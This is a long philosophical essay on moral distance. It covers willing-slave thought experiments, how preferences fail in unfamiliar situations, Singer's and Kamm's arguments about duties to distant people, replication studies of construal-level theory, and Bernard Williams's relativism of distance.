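# Moral distance and what becomes of preferences in unfamiliar situations

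## What makes a situation morally distant

Moral distance is how far a situation is from the ones in which a person's preferences and moral judgements formed, though writers also use the phrase for several other things. People form these preferences and judgements through a fairly narrow range of experience, such as family, neighbours, work, illness and the news. They then apply them to people on other continents, societies that vanished long ago and creatures nobody has met. Philosophers disagree about how this distance affects a judgement, and some think it has no effect.

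One morally distant situation is the creation of a race of willing slaves, conscious beings who want to serve, enjoy serving, and would be miserable if freed. *By default, avoid ambiguous distant situations* (2019), by Stuart Armstrong, who works on specifying human values precisely enough for machines to act on them, collects fictional examples. One is the Ood of the television series *Doctor Who*, whom a character calls a "basic slave race". Another is the house elves in Eliezer Yudkowsky's retelling of Harry Potter, where Harry thinks that their maker was unspeakably evil, but also that Hermione is wrong to keep them from the chores they love. A third is Douglas Adams's animal that wants people to eat it. Arthur Dent finds it heartless to eat an animal that invites him to, but Zaphod Beeblebrox replies that this is better than eating one that doesn't want to be eaten.

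A reader who is sure that slavery is wrong will probably hesitate over cases like the house elf. She would say slavery is wrong because masters hold slaves by force, and because slaves suffer and would leave if they could. None of this is true of the elf. Yet her conviction does not disappear, because it is hard to tell whether the elf's condition is slavery without the bad parts or something worse, in which the master controls the slave's will too. She still does not want to be a slave herself, and she can see that freeing a willing slave against his wishes does him no good. It is much less clear whether anyone should change what he wants, or should have created him at all.

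A commenter under Armstrong's post imagined a wizard who brainwashes a free person into willing slavery. The commenter supposes that most people would restore the victim's desire for freedom, although the victim now wants just what the house elf wants. So present wants alone cannot settle what we should do. One reply was that the victim's earlier self had preferences about her own future, which restoring her partly satisfies, whereas the elf never had an earlier self. Another commenter asked whether we should change the elves if someone kind had created them by magic and they could not understand what freedom would involve. The same commenter asked about a whole world, happier than ours, whose inhabitants could not even conceive of liberty, and came to think the cases really are ambiguous, which seems fair.

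### Four things called moral distance

Most of the philosophical literature uses "moral distance" to mean the gap between an agent and the people her acts affect. *Moral Distance*, a 2003 special issue of the philosophy journal *The Monist*, separated physical distance from affective distance, meaning the lack of any special tie of family, friendship or community, and asked whether distance in time raises similar concerns. Physical and affective distance can vary independently, and it is not obvious which one matters morally. Colin McGinn, in *Moral Distance*, suggests that intimacy may be the underlying factor and that space and time merely correlate with it. He adds similarity of mind as another factor, so his extreme case is a jellyfish-like creature in a remote galaxy two million years from now. Art and Popular Culture's *Killing a Chinese Mandarin* quotes the historian Carlo Ginzburg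 asking where distance becomes extreme distance, at which compassion may fail altogether. But distance from the victims need not make a situation unfamiliar. When a child is starving overseas, we still understand what starvation is and that it is bad for her.

The philosopher Bernard Williams thought of moral distance as a distance between whole ways of life. As Miranda Fricker explains in *The Relativism of Blame and Williams' Relativism of Distance*, he called a confrontation with another outlook real if a group of people could adopt that outlook in their actual circumstances without deceiving themselves or losing their hold on reality. Otherwise, he called it notional. His examples of outlooks that nobody can now adopt are the lives of a Bronze Age chief and a medieval samurai. He thought that confrontations between practically all present-day cultures are real. By this measure, someone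 living in Kyoto today is closer to a living stranger on the other side of the world than to a medieval samurai from the same city.

Psychologists use "distance" in a different sense. *The effect of psychological distance on intertemporal choice of the reward processing* defines psychological distance as how far a thing lies outside the perceiver's direct experience, in time, space, social relation or likelihood. According to construal-level theory, people think more abstractly about whatever is distant in any of these ways. Some psychologists inferred that distant wrongs should look worse, since moral rules are more abstract than practical considerations.

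The evidence for the theory has weakened considerably. In 2026 Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, in *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction*, reported a test with 11,775 participants from 27 countries and regions. The effect of distance in time on abstraction was 0.08 standard deviations, compared with 0.92 in the original study. The effect was 0.04 for space, compared with 0.55 originally, and 0.03 for likelihood. Social distance had an effect opposite to the one predicted, but it disappeared once the researchers controlled for how pleasant the answer options sounded. Defenders of the theory replied in *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* that the project had used inattentive participants, bad translations and weak manipulations of distance. Their reanalysis and new replication both showed an effect of time, which reopens the question for that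 dimension more than for the other three.

The best cross-cultural study of whether distant wrongs look worse found that they look less bad. For *Moral parochialism and contextual contingency across seven societies*, Fessler, Barrett and colleagues (2015) read 237 adults short stories of plain wrongs, such as a theft, an unprovoked wife-beating, a bribed witness and a rape. Five of the societies were small-scale, including the Tsimane' and the Shuar of South America, and the other two samples came from a Ukrainian village and Californian cities. Participants rated each act, then rated it again as if it had happened long ago, and again as if it had happened far away in another society. In all seven societies, people judged the acts less bad at a distance. The follow-up questions always came after the first rating and in the same order, so some participants may have taken them as a hint to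 change their answer. Even at face value, the finding concerns only how strongly people condemn acts they still recognise, such as a theft long ago.

The case of the willing slaves, unlike the old theft, is distant from the experience in which values formed. Armstrong remarks that ancient China is morally further from us than *Star Wars* is, even for modern Chinese people. He does not explain why, but the reason seems clear. *Star Wars* has starships and aliens, but any cinemagoer already knows how to feel about its friendships, betrayals and tyrants. A Shang king who sacrificed captives to his ancestors was human and lived on this planet, but a modern reader has far less idea what loyalty or piety meant in his court. Elsewhere Armstrong draws the same contrast between possible futures. A world with spaceships and present-day morality is just "today's world—with lasers!", and nobody need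 worry about how to judge it. A world with voluntary human slaves is morally distant, and so perhaps is one full of close but inexact computer copies of people. An unfamiliar situation is morally distant only if it disturbs something that the person's judgements relied on.

### Preferences, and two ways they fail to cohere

A preference ranks one state of affairs above another. Hardly anyone ranks whole worlds, so Armstrong's basic unit is the partial preference, which compares two situations that differ in one respect and holds everything else as usual. Someone who thinks "I wish I was rich" pictures herself rich and then poor, with the same friends, health and laws. Not wanting to walk down an alley for fear of a mugging is another partial preference. Such preferences vary in strength and are implicitly about ordinary life. In ordinary life, wealth goes together with comfort, safety and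 status, which are part of its web of connotations, so the person who wishes for wealth has never had to decide which of them she wants. Her wish therefore gives little guidance about a world where everyone is rich, or where money doesn't buy safety.

People also have meta-preferences, which are preferences about which preferences to have or how to settle conflicts among them. Examples include wanting to be more generous and a nervous passenger's wish to lose his fear of flying. A meta-preference does not automatically override other preferences. In Armstrong's example, a vague desire to live up to some formal standard of behaviour need not overrule a strong love for a particular person.

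In a morally distant situation, preferences that used to be compatible can contradict each other. *New circumstances, new values?* (Armstrong, 2017) gives the example of two opinions that most people hold together, that there is nothing wrong with a pleasant ten-minute conversation with someone they disagree with, and that it is bad to brainwash people into obedient followers who will betray all their old ideals. These opinions conflict if such a conversation is also an act of brainwashing. Nobody has had to choose between them, because no human can currently overwhelm most others in ten minutes of friendly talk. Someone persuasive enough would force the choice, since both opinions would apply in full to the same conversation.

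A preference can also disappear when the concept it relies on breaks down. In *Go west, young man!*, Armstrong considers people who learned, as a specific moral rule, that the sick deserve sympathy. Suppose they come to think that "disease" is only a loose bundle of features that usually occur together. Little changes for those whose rule was an instance of a wider concern about harm, but those who held it as a rule about the sick lose the preference along with the concept. They are left with no reason for or against sympathy in the doubtful cases.

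The two failures call for different treatment. When preferences contradict each other, one can weigh them and look for a compromise. When no preference applies, there is nothing to weigh, and it is easy to mistake this for indifference. *Toy model piece #3* shows the effect of that mistake in a small model. Armstrong describes worlds only by how many people are smiling, from 0 to 100, and whether there is art or chocolate. The present world has art and 45 people smiling. He then introduces a preference for more smiles that applies only near the present, in worlds with art and between 40 and 50 smiles. Such a world scores *n*/5 − 9, where *n* is the number of people smiling, so scores run from −1 at 40 smiles to 1 at 50. All other worlds lie outside the preference and score 0.

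But the present world also scores 0, so a world of chocolate in which nobody smiles ties with it and beats a world with art and 44 smiles, which scores −0.2. The person in the model never compared these worlds, yet the chocolate world gets a fairly favourable score. To correct this, Armstrong has to add a second preference that lowers the scores of distant worlds, applying the default penalty he had already proposed in his post on willing slaves.

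The case of the willing slaves seems to involve both failures. Respecting what people want contradicts rejecting servitude. Many people may also have no view on whether consent counts when the master designed the desire to give it, since in their experience nobody designs desires to order.

### Why distance is hard to measure

Armstrong can classify worlds as close or distant in his model only because he first picked two features and chose a range. By that standard, a world with art and 51 smiles is distant, and exactly as distant as the chocolate world where nobody smiles. Other features or a wider range would sort the worlds differently, and the model provides no way to tell which choice is right.

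Physical distance raises the same problem. *More Drowning Children* describes a surgeon who is operating on a patient in China through a telepresence robot when a medical student watching there starts to choke. The surgeon is thousands of miles away but, for practical purposes, in the room. We must decide whether location or the ability to step in matters before we can call the student near or far.

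*Distance Functions are Hard*, an online essay by a writer who had tried and failed to make such measures work, generalises the point. Take the claim that Lincoln would not have been impeached if he hadn't been assassinated. To assess it, we look for the world most like ours in which he wasn't assassinated. That could be the world where Booth missed, the one where Lincoln survived the wound, or the one where somebody uncovered the plot the day before, and the historical facts don't determine which is closest. The essay concludes, with medium confidence, that the measure needed in such cases is likely to be value-laden, so defining it is as hard as the question about values it was meant to help answer.

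Counting small steps does not solve this problem. The essay's author and a few colleagues once proposed that two mathematical proofs use the same ideas if minor edits can turn one into the other, with a valid proof at every stage. They then noticed that one can add a short, entirely different proof to the end of a long one and delete the long one bit by bit. Each edit is minor, but the ideas have all changed by the end. A society could presumably drift into willing servitude in the same way, through reforms that each seemed minor.

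One reader of the essay objected that face-recognition systems learn a usable measure of distance between pictures. That is true, but the right answer there depends on whether two pictures show the same person, which people already agree on. They have no such agreement about which societies are morally alike. Another reader argued that agents with very different values could nearly all adopt one common measure with negligible loss to any of them. A third replied that "nearly all" presupposes a way of counting sets of values, which is itself a value judgement. The second reader's argument shows at most that people might settle on a measure as a convention. They would still not know where on the scale their judgements become unreliable.

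Even an explicit test of moral distance can give unintended results. Williams's test is whether a group could really live by the other outlook. Fricker argues that this makes the Victorians morally distant too, since no group today could sincerely deny women the vote or feel shame at a bare ankle. Williams had not meant to exclude the Victorians. Gray (2024), in *Distance Relativism and the Limits of Moral Assessment*, thinks a different reading of "outlook" can meet the objection. Choosing that reading would again mean deciding which differences matter.

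The main views disagree about whether distance of any of these kinds changes what a person ought to judge, makes judging pointless, or makes the concepts she judges with break down. This disagreement rests on further disputes about whether she has a preference about a situation before she meets it, whether her reaction to an imagined case is evidence of anything, which of her preferences still have meaning in unfamiliar situations, and what she should do when her preferences no longer guide her.

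## The view that distance from those affected changes nothing

On the simplest of the main views, anyone who ought to help a stranger in front of her ought equally to help a stranger in the same need who is thousands of miles away or will be born centuries from now. Distance here means the miles or years between an act and the people it affects. Defenders accept that distant situations often differ from near ones in other ways. They claim only that when two situations differ only in distance, the same judgement applies equally to both.

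Suppose a man thinks he must pull a child out of a river because she is drowning and he can save her with little sacrifice. He has the same reason to save any drowning child he could rescue with little sacrifice, wherever she is. If he thinks another child has a weaker claim on him, he has to identify a further fact about her case and explain why it matters. The distance between them seems unlikely to be such a fact.

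### Singer's argument

In *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972), Peter Singer applied this reasoning to the people then dying in East Bengal. According to Giving What We Can's *Famine, Affluence and Morality, by Peter Singer*, the essay inspired the modern movement for effective giving.

Singer starts from the premise that suffering and death from lack of food, shelter and medical care are bad. He doesn't defend this, and few readers would need him to. His second, more contentious premise is that if we can prevent something bad without sacrificing anything of comparable moral importance, we ought to do it. A sacrifice of comparable importance would mean causing something just as bad, doing something wrong in itself, or giving up an equally important good. He adds the factual premise that people in rich countries can prevent some of these deaths with money they would otherwise spend on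 things like new clothes. It follows that they ought to give the money away, and that they do wrong if they keep it.

Taken literally, the principle requires people to keep giving until giving more would harm them about as much as it would help others. Singer also offers a weaker version, which requires us to prevent bad things only when we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. He thinks following even this version would transform life in rich countries. He gives the example of a child drowning in a shallow pond. A passer-by ought to wade in, because muddy clothes are trivial compared with a death. Singer says it makes no moral difference whether the person who needs help is a neighbour's child ten yards away or a Bengali ten thousand miles away whose name we will never know.

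Neither version of the principle mentions distance, and Singer thinks this needs little defence. He argues that anyone who accepts some principle of impartiality or equality cannot discriminate against a person merely because she is far away. We may be more likely to help someone nearby, but it doesn't follow that we ought to help that person first. Singer concedes that we may know better what a neighbour needs than what a famine victim in India needs, and may be better placed to provide it. That would be a reason to help the neighbour first, and it may once have justified looking after the poor of one's own town. Singer thinks it no longer does, because relief organisations have observers in famine areas who can direct a donor's money almost as effectively as the donor could spend it on his own block.

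Defenders of the view treat most apparent counterexamples the way Singer treats this one. When distance seems to matter, they look for something that usually accompanies it, such as ignorance or inability to help, and give weight to that instead.

The pond case gives the principle only limited support. Nearly everyone agrees that we should save the drowning child, but several principles would explain why we should, and some of them involve nearness. Perhaps we have a strong duty to rescue people we come across and a weaker one to look for others who need help. We would have to compare cases more carefully to rule this out.

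### Unger's paired cases

The philosopher Peter Unger made such comparisons in *Living High and Letting Die* (1996). In one of his cases, you have spent years restoring a vintage Mercedes, your only luxury. On a country road you meet a birdwatcher who has gashed his leg on barbed wire while trespassing. He will lose the leg unless you drive him to hospital, but his blood would ruin the leather seats, and repairs would cost more than $5,000. You drive away. In the paired case, a letter from UNICEF asks you for $100. You correctly believe that over thirty more children will soon die if you don't send it, but you throw the letter away.

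Most people think the driver behaved terribly and the person who threw away the letter did nothing wrong. Yet helping would have cost the driver fifty times as much and saved a leg rather than thirty lives, and the injured man was partly to blame for his injury. If those were the only differences, throwing away the letter ought to seem much worse.

Unger tests the remaining differences, including distance, with further cases. In one, the wounded man contacts the driver by radio from some miles away, and ignoring him still seems wrong. Unger concludes that our leniency about ignoring the letter does not reflect our deeper values. He thinks we are lenient because the children's need is inconspicuous and because giving feels futile, since a vast number of people will still need help however much we give.

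Unger's method assumes that a feature which makes no difference in one pair of cases makes none in any other, a claim the philosopher Shelly Kagan had criticised in *The Additive Fallacy* (1988). The man on the radio has asked this particular driver for help, and perhaps a personal appeal creates a strong duty at any distance, while nearness creates one when nobody has asked for help. Unger's cases are good evidence that distance doesn't always matter, but weaker evidence that it never matters.

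### People who will live later

The same dispute arises about time. Economists who compare costs and benefits across years often use a social discount rate, which reduces the weight of an effect by a fixed percentage for each year of delay. At a rate *r*, an effect *t* years from now counts for 1/(1 + *r*)^*t* of the same effect today. If we applied a rate of 5% to deaths, one death today would count as much as about 39 billion deaths in 500 years. At 1%, the figure would be about 145 deaths.

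In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit argue that we shouldn't discount future harms and benefits merely because they come later. They reject the usual reasons for such a discount. If predictions about the far future are more often wrong, we should discount for improbability, which doesn't rise at a steady rate with time and is low for some distant effects, such as the radioactivity of nuclear waste. If our successors are richer than we are, an extra dollar would do them less good. That is a reason to give less weight to extra dollars for rich people, whenever they live, but not to give less weight to their deaths. Money invested now will grow, so compensating people later may be cheaper than preventing a loss now, but that doesn't make the harm itself smaller, and some harms can't be compensated.

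Cowen and Parfit also note that distance in space correlates with many of the same things as distance in time, yet nobody concludes that we should discount the effects of our acts by some percentage per yard. I find this their most persuasive comparison, if only because a spatial discount rate immediately sounds absurd.

The hardest objection to giving up discounting is that if people who live later count equally, and there will be enormously many of them, present people might have to save most of their income. Kenneth Arrow, in *Discounting, Morality, and Gaming* (1999), took this as a reason to let each generation give itself extra weight. Cowen and Parfit reply that if no generation has to sacrifice more than a certain amount, we should simply say so. A discount rate would also excuse us from preventing a distant catastrophe that we could avert with almost no sacrifice. Their reply seems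 right, but it concedes the premise that defenders of nearness start from, that people may sometimes favour themselves over others whose interests matter just as much.

### Hume and Smith on sympathy

In *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40), David Hume observes that we sympathise more with people near us than with people far away, and more with our countrymen than with foreigners. Yet we approve of the same good qualities in China as in England. A man may love his diligent servant more than he loves Marcus Brutus, whom he knows only from history, without thinking the servant more admirable. Hume argues that we correct for our position, much as we correct for the apparent size of distant objects. People could hardly discuss character if everyone judged only from their own position, so they learn to take a common point of view.

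Hume's account supports the view that distance changes nothing, but only for the person judging. Hume thinks we assess people's characters by how they treat those in their narrow circle, and we don't expect them to care equally about everyone. An English reader can consistently think that a mother in China and a mother in England should each put her own child first. His judgement doesn't vary with his distance from either family, but he is approving of partiality. Singer also needs the claim that the agent's distance from the people she could help is irrelevant.

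In *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759), Adam Smith imagines a humane European learning that an earthquake has swallowed up the whole of China. The man would express his sorrow, reflect on how precarious life is, and go back to his business. If he were going to lose his little finger tomorrow, he wouldn't sleep tonight. But he would be horrified at the idea of sacrificing a hundred million Chinese lives to save the finger. Smith thinks sympathy is far too weak to account for this. He thinks conscience restrains the man by making him look at himself as an impartial spectator would and see that he is only one of the multitude.

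Smith nevertheless denies that we have a duty to be anxious about remote misfortunes. He thinks nature wisely made us care little about people we can neither help nor hurt. That was roughly true of a Scottish reader and the people of China in 1759, but a modern donor can help a distant child with malaria. Smith's reason for indifference therefore no longer applies, much as Singer says the old reason for local charity no longer does.

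### Kamm's defence of nearness

Frances Kamm argues that nearness can itself strengthen a duty to help. In *The new problem of distance in morality*, Kamm (2004) describes the standard question as whether, other things being equal, we have a stronger duty to aid strangers just because they are physically near. The question reasonably leaves out duties other than aid, since hardly anyone thinks poisoning a well abroad is less wrong than poisoning one at home.

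Singer's comparison of the neighbour's child with the Bengali is a poor test of whether distance matters, because the two also differ in nationality, in visibility and in how many other people could help. Kamm constructs a better pair in *Intricate Ethics*, which *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* examines. In Near Alone, a traveller in a foreign country walks past a pond and sees many children drowning. Only she can save one of them, and to do it she must put the $500 in her pocket into a machine that sets off rescue equipment. In Far Alone, the children are drowning in a distant part of that country. Again, only she knows about them and only she can save one, by putting $500 into the same kind of machine.

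The two cases match in what she must pay, what she must do, how certain she is to succeed, how many children are in danger and how many she can save. In both, the children are strangers and foreigners to her. Even so, many readers feel that refusing is worse in Near Alone.

The one remaining difference besides distance is that the traveller sees the nearby children but only knows about the distant ones. Kamm recognises that the reaction might be explained by salience, meaning how forcefully the children's need strikes the traveller. She therefore considers versions in which the need is equally salient in both places, and reports that the duty still seems stronger when the children are near. She concludes that nearness explains the reaction.

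Kamm doesn't think a reaction of this kind is enough by itself. On her account, a factor has moral weight only if a theory explains why. Her theory begins with a prerogative most people accept, to give our own interests and projects more weight than they would have from an impartial standpoint. As a University of Southampton summary puts it, what is close to a person "looms larger" from her own perspective. Kamm suggests that someone who takes advantage of this perspective may also acquire duties from it. If the traveller may care especially about what is hers, perhaps she must also take special care of what is associated with her, including the area around her or her means of helping.

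The idea is appealing because it attaches duties as well as privileges to partiality. But Kamm offers it only as a possibility, and *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* finds nothing in her book that comes closer to a full theory. It is also unclear why location should generate the duty. The traveller seems more closely associated with her colleagues, or with people whose goods she buys, than with a pond she is passing. And if the duty comes from using the prerogative, someone who never favours herself wouldn't have it. She would have no more reason to save a child right in front of her than one across the country, which is close to what Singer says about everyone.

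Kamm's reference to the agent's means matters because she can't have only nearness to a person's body in mind. She imagines someone with arms long enough to reach a pond at the other end of India, who seems to have as strong a duty as a person standing beside it. The surgeon who operates in China through a robot is in much the same position. But if arms and robots can make someone near, a bank transfer might too, and then the donor is near the famine victim. Kamm has to explain why a machine that rescues a child when someone puts in $500 does not bring the traveller near the child.

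Others accept that rescue differs from ordinary giving but deny that distance is the reason. In *Distance, Determinacy and the Duty to Aid*, Igneski (2001) replies to Kamm that the difference depends on how determinate the situation is. At the pond, there is a particular person to save and a particular thing to do, while world poverty leaves a donor some choice about whom to help, when and how. This explains why walking past the pond seems worse than ignoring a charity's letter. The traveller's task is equally definite in Near Alone and Far Alone, so on this account the two duties should be equally strong.

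The dispute has some practical importance for the treatment of refugees. Anna Hartford notes that if nearness strengthens duties, the nearest countries will have the greatest obligation to refugees, even though they may not be the most able to help. Refugees also make dangerous journeys to get close enough to strengthen their claim. Someone who thinks nearness matters could accept these unwelcome consequences, but it is hard to believe that surviving a crossing in an overcrowded boat strengthens a family's claim to safety when the family that stayed behind is in just as much danger.

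### Separating distance from what accompanies it

People judge refusing to help worse in Near Alone than in Far Alone, and Singer's followers and Kamm often both assume that distance causes the difference. The usual argument against trusting these reactions adds that distance is morally irrelevant, and concludes that people can be convinced of a moral difference where there is none. Kamm rejects the claim that distance is irrelevant, but her own argument also depends on distance causing the reaction.

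The psychologists Jonas Nagel and Michael Waldmann tested that shared claim in *Deconfounding distance effects in judgments of moral obligation* (2013). In earlier studies, the near victim was often also a member of the potential helper's group, easier to help, or more salient than the far victim. Nagel and Waldmann ran five experiments that varied distance while holding such factors constant, and asked participants how strongly the potential helper was obliged to help. They analysed the results with both Bayesian and conventional statistics, which matters because a conventional test can fail to find an effect without giving much evidence that there isn't one.

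In these experiments, distance alone did not affect how obliged people thought the agent was to help. Kamm's cases produced a slight difference in the direction she expected, but *Singer vs Kamm on Distance* reports that Nagel and Waldmann traced it to informational directness, meaning how directly the victim's suffering reaches the agent. Seeing a child drown, for example, is more direct than hearing about it. When directness was held constant, moving the victim further away made no difference to people's ratings, even though the study had considerable statistical power to detect one.

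A related experiment concerned the agent's means of helping, which Kamm also thinks important. In *Spatial distance, availability of means, and moral obligation judgments* (2013), Nagel and Waldmann found that people can feel a stronger obligation when those means are close to the victim. This supports Kamm less than it might appear to, because people could be responding to how effective the help would be. A boat moored beside a drowning man, for example, is usually more use to him than one across the lake.

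These results concern what people say about distances in stories they read. Someone who treats two written cases alike might still walk past a charity's poster more easily than a child in a pond. But Kamm also relies on reactions to described cases, so the evidence counts against her. She considered whether nearness is only a rule of thumb for other morally important factors and doubted that they could explain its apparent significance, but one of them apparently does for her central pair of cases.

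The results are less of a problem for Singer. His principle doesn't depend on why people neglect the distant poor, so he can accept that directness rather than distance makes people feel more obliged at the pond, provided that directness is also morally irrelevant.

### Construal level theory

A separate line of research began with how people think about distant things and only later turned to morality. Construal level theory, which links distance with abstract thinking, has a plausible rationale. Someone whose friend is getting married in a year thinks about love and celebration. The day before the wedding, she thinks about what to wear and how to get there from her hotel. *The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal* adds that abstract features change less over distance. A year ahead, she can know why she will attend but not whether it will rain.

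In *Judging near and distant virtue and vice* (2008), Tal Eyal, Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope reported four studies that supported the idea that people judge distant acts more strictly because they think about them more abstractly. Participants judged offensive acts, such as eating one's dead dog, more harshly when they imagined them further off in time or from a more detached social perspective. They also judged good acts, such as adopting a disabled child, more favourably when further off in time.

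If this were right, people would be applying stricter standards to strangers and to the future than to themselves. That would be a difficulty for the view that distance changes nothing, because anyone who wanted consistent judgements would have to decide which standard was correct.

Han Gong and Douglas Medin repeated and extended some of this work in *Construal levels and moral judgment* (2012), and came to the opposite conclusion. Žeželj and Jokić (2014) then tried to resolve the disagreement with four larger studies, in *Replication of Experiments Evaluating Impact of Psychological Distance on Moral Judgment*. They found no systematic effect of distance in time. Social distance made judgements more extreme, as Eyal and her colleagues had reported. But when Žeželj and Jokić induced people to think abstractly without changing the distance, judgements became less extreme, as Gong and Medin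 had found. This last result is a problem for the theory that distance makes people harsher by making them think abstractly.

The large multi-laboratory study by Calderon and colleagues tested the earlier step, whether distance leads to abstraction. Participants chose between two descriptions of everyday actions. For example, locking a door could be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house", and the second counts as more abstract. To vary distance in time, the researchers asked participants to imagine doing these things tomorrow or next year. For space, they described a new flat in the participant's own city or in a distant one. For social distance, they described somebody similar or dissimilar to the participant, and for likelihood, a friend with a 95% or a 5% chance of getting a job that would mean moving house.

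The original experiment on time had 32 participants, and the one on space had 68. Each of the four new experiments had more than 2,900. The effect of time was the only one in the predicted direction that was statistically distinguishable from zero, and it was about a third of one extra abstract choice out of 19. Half the earlier experiments in the field had roughly a 5% chance or less of detecting an effect that small, so either they were studying much larger effects under special conditions, or the published record contains many false positives. Calderon and colleagues cite a reanalysis by Maier and others that points to false positives, since it found an average effect near zero after correcting for publication bias. Replication Index's *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit* (2022) had reached a similar conclusion on statistical grounds before the new data came in, while allowing that such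 a large sample might produce a statistically significant result.

Calderon and colleagues report figures that bear on several of the defenders' complaints about the project. About 17% of participants failed a question about their instructions. When the researchers left these people out, the estimate for time stayed at 0.08 standard deviations, though the range of uncertainty then just included zero. If bad translations had hidden a real effect, it should have varied with language, but the researchers found no sign of this. Laboratories where people perceived a bigger difference in distance did not obtain bigger effects either. The defenders object that these checks didn't test the actual manipulations. This objection has some basis, since participants rated the wording of an experiment they had not taken part in.

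Some evidence also favours the defenders. People tended to choose the more pleasant-sounding description, which masked part of the effect of time. For equally pleasant descriptions, the estimate rises to 0.12 standard deviations. The task also measured only one kind of abstraction, the difference between why someone does a thing and how. A second commentary, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, raises further questions about measurement and urges researchers to revise the theory as evidence accumulates instead of declaring it a success or a failure.

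That is sensible advice for psychologists, and time may well turn out to affect abstraction. But it would be a mistake to base conclusions about moral judgement on that effect. The theory predicts harsher judgement of distant wrongs only if distance makes people think much more abstractly and abstract thinking makes them harsher. The best evidence for the first step shows at most a very small effect, and the evidence for the second is conflicting. Fessler and colleagues found that people judged distant wrongs more leniently, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts.

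### Bias or reason

If a better experiment showed that people feel less obliged to help those further away, with everything else held constant, Singer could call this a bias and Kamm could call it a response to a real moral consideration. The experiment alone couldn't settle which of them was right, because people can be mistaken about what matters morally.

It would help to know whether people stand by the difference once they notice it. Someone who reads only Far Alone may think the traveller can keep her money. If he then reads Near Alone, sees that only the distance has changed, and wants to revise his answer, distance was a bias by his own standards. If he insists that the nearby child has the stronger claim, he needs an explanation of the kind Kamm tries to give. The stability of the effect also matters, because a genuine reason for treating distant wrongs more severely shouldn't become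 a reason for treating them more leniently when an experimenter changes the method.

Nearness most plausibly works as a rule of thumb. A person usually knows more about those around her, can help them more reliably, and is more likely to be the only one who can. Attending to nearby people is a good habit when these things are true. In Far Alone, the traveller is far away but knows as much and can help as effectively as she could at the pond, so the habit gives her no good reason to keep the $500.

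Directness needs the same scrutiny. Seeing that someone needs help is often better evidence than a report, but the traveller in Far Alone already knows the children are drowning. Perhaps a person who can watch a child drown is more callous than one who can ignore a letter. That would be a reason to think worse of him and would explain much of our reaction to the pond case, but it would not give the child in front of him a stronger claim to help.

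Someone who wants to treat near and far consistently could do more for distant strangers, or could decide that he owes little to the child in the pond. Hardly anyone is willing to accept the second option. The main strength of Singer's side is that people are surer that they must save the child than they are of any principle that would excuse them from helping elsewhere. Someone could still agree with Singer about distance but reject his demanding answer about how much people must give up.

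All these arguments depend on the person judging being able to recognise the same need in both places. A drowning child's need is easy to recognise, even if she is ten thousand miles away or will be born in 500 years. It is harder when the distant people live in a way that the judge could not adopt herself, and Bernard Williams thought that some of her judgements lose their point in such cases.

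## The view that judgement loses its point across a great distance

Bernard Williams thought that we can understand a way of life well and still have no use for calling it right or wrong, because nobody could live that way any more. He called this view the relativism of distance, meaning distance between whole ways of life. He introduced it in *The Truth in Relativism* (1974–75), using distinctions that he meant to apply equally to scientific theories. He developed it as a view about ethics a decade later in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy*.

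### Ordinary relativism

Relativists try to explain away disagreements that nobody can settle. Protagoras, the first known relativist, considered a wind that feels cold to one person and warm to another. He held that the wind is cold for the first person and warm for the second, so they don't disagree. The matching view in ethics is that "right" means "right for a given society".

Williams thinks people can't mean their rules to hold only for themselves, and that it is always "too early or too late" for this kind of relativism. People who have never thought of any way of life but their own can't have intended that limit, because they had nobody to exclude. Once they meet another society, they have to decide what to make of it, and their existing rules don't settle that.

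Williams pointed out that when some relativists conclude it is wrong to judge other societies, they use "wrong" in the very sense they have ruled out. In *Interlude* (1972) he adds that knowing what function a society's values serve doesn't help others decide how to treat that society. Other countries couldn't have used such knowledge to decide how to respond to Nazi Germany, and the government of Ghana couldn't use it to decide how to treat what remains of traditional Ashanti society.

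Williams also doesn't limit judgement to people who share our concepts. In one of his examples, newcomers who reject human sacrifice meet people who practise it. The two groups understand the ritual differently, but the newcomers' horror needn't rest on a misunderstanding, because they can see that someone is deliberately killing a captive.

Still, Williams doubts that a person who does not believe in objective values, and who knows how much values vary and why, can carry on exactly as before. She could keep saying that her own society is right and all the others are wrong, but he calls this a "remarkably inadequate response". He proposes instead that other societies lie at varying distances from ours, and that at a great enough distance the question of right and wrong no longer arises.

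### Real and notional confrontation

A confrontation, in Williams's sense, requires two outlooks that exclude each other and people who know about both. Porto Macedo (2020), in *Is Bernard Williams' Distance Relativism Really Defeated by Heidi Hurd's Attack*, describes the simplest case, where the two sides give opposite answers to the same question, such as whether abortion is moral. Outlooks with very different concepts might share no such question, but they would still exclude each other if nobody could live by both.

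Williams calls an outlook a real option for people who already hold it, or who could adopt it without deceiving themselves or losing their hold on reality, and could justify the change. A confrontation between two outlooks is real when both are real options for some group. Otherwise it is notional.

Williams observes that people can be mistaken about their options. Enthusiasts may think they can revive a lost way of life when they can't, and others may fail to see what they would gain by changing. Some options are also one-way. For example, members of surviving traditional societies can take up some version of modern technological life, but modern city-dwellers can't take up a traditional way of life, however nostalgic they feel.

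Williams's relativist claim is that words like "good", "bad", "right" and "wrong" have a proper use only in real confrontations. In a notional one, questions of appraisal "do not genuinely arise", because the outlook lacks the relation to our concerns that gives appraisal its point. He says little about that relation, but the rough idea seems clear. When people could join a movement, calling it wrong can affect whether they join it, oppose it or let their children grow up in it, whereas calling a Bronze Age chief's way of life wrong affects no such choice.

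An outlook can be out of reach and still be open to judgement. No chemist today could sincerely believe in phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, because the theory conflicts with so much that chemists know, but everyone can still say that it was false. Williams thinks scientists can come to agree because of how the world is, and that nothing similar explains why people change their ethical outlook.

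### A Bronze Age king

The Shang kings of Bronze Age China killed captives as offerings to the royal ancestors, who they believed could send rain or spoil a harvest. The kings thought they had to kill these captives and a modern reader thinks nobody may, so the two outlooks are incompatible.

A group today could copy some of the king's practices without sharing his outlook. Enthusiasts might cast bronze vessels and learn the rites, and a murderous sect might even kill someone, but the sect would be hiding a crime from the police, whereas the king was performing a public duty. To share his outlook, either group would also have to forget what everyone around them knows about rain. Williams thinks that reviving such a life across a whole modern society would take a vast shared illusion, and that clearing away modern industrial life first is equally impossible. So the confrontation is notional,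 and calling the Shang way of life wrong serves no purpose.

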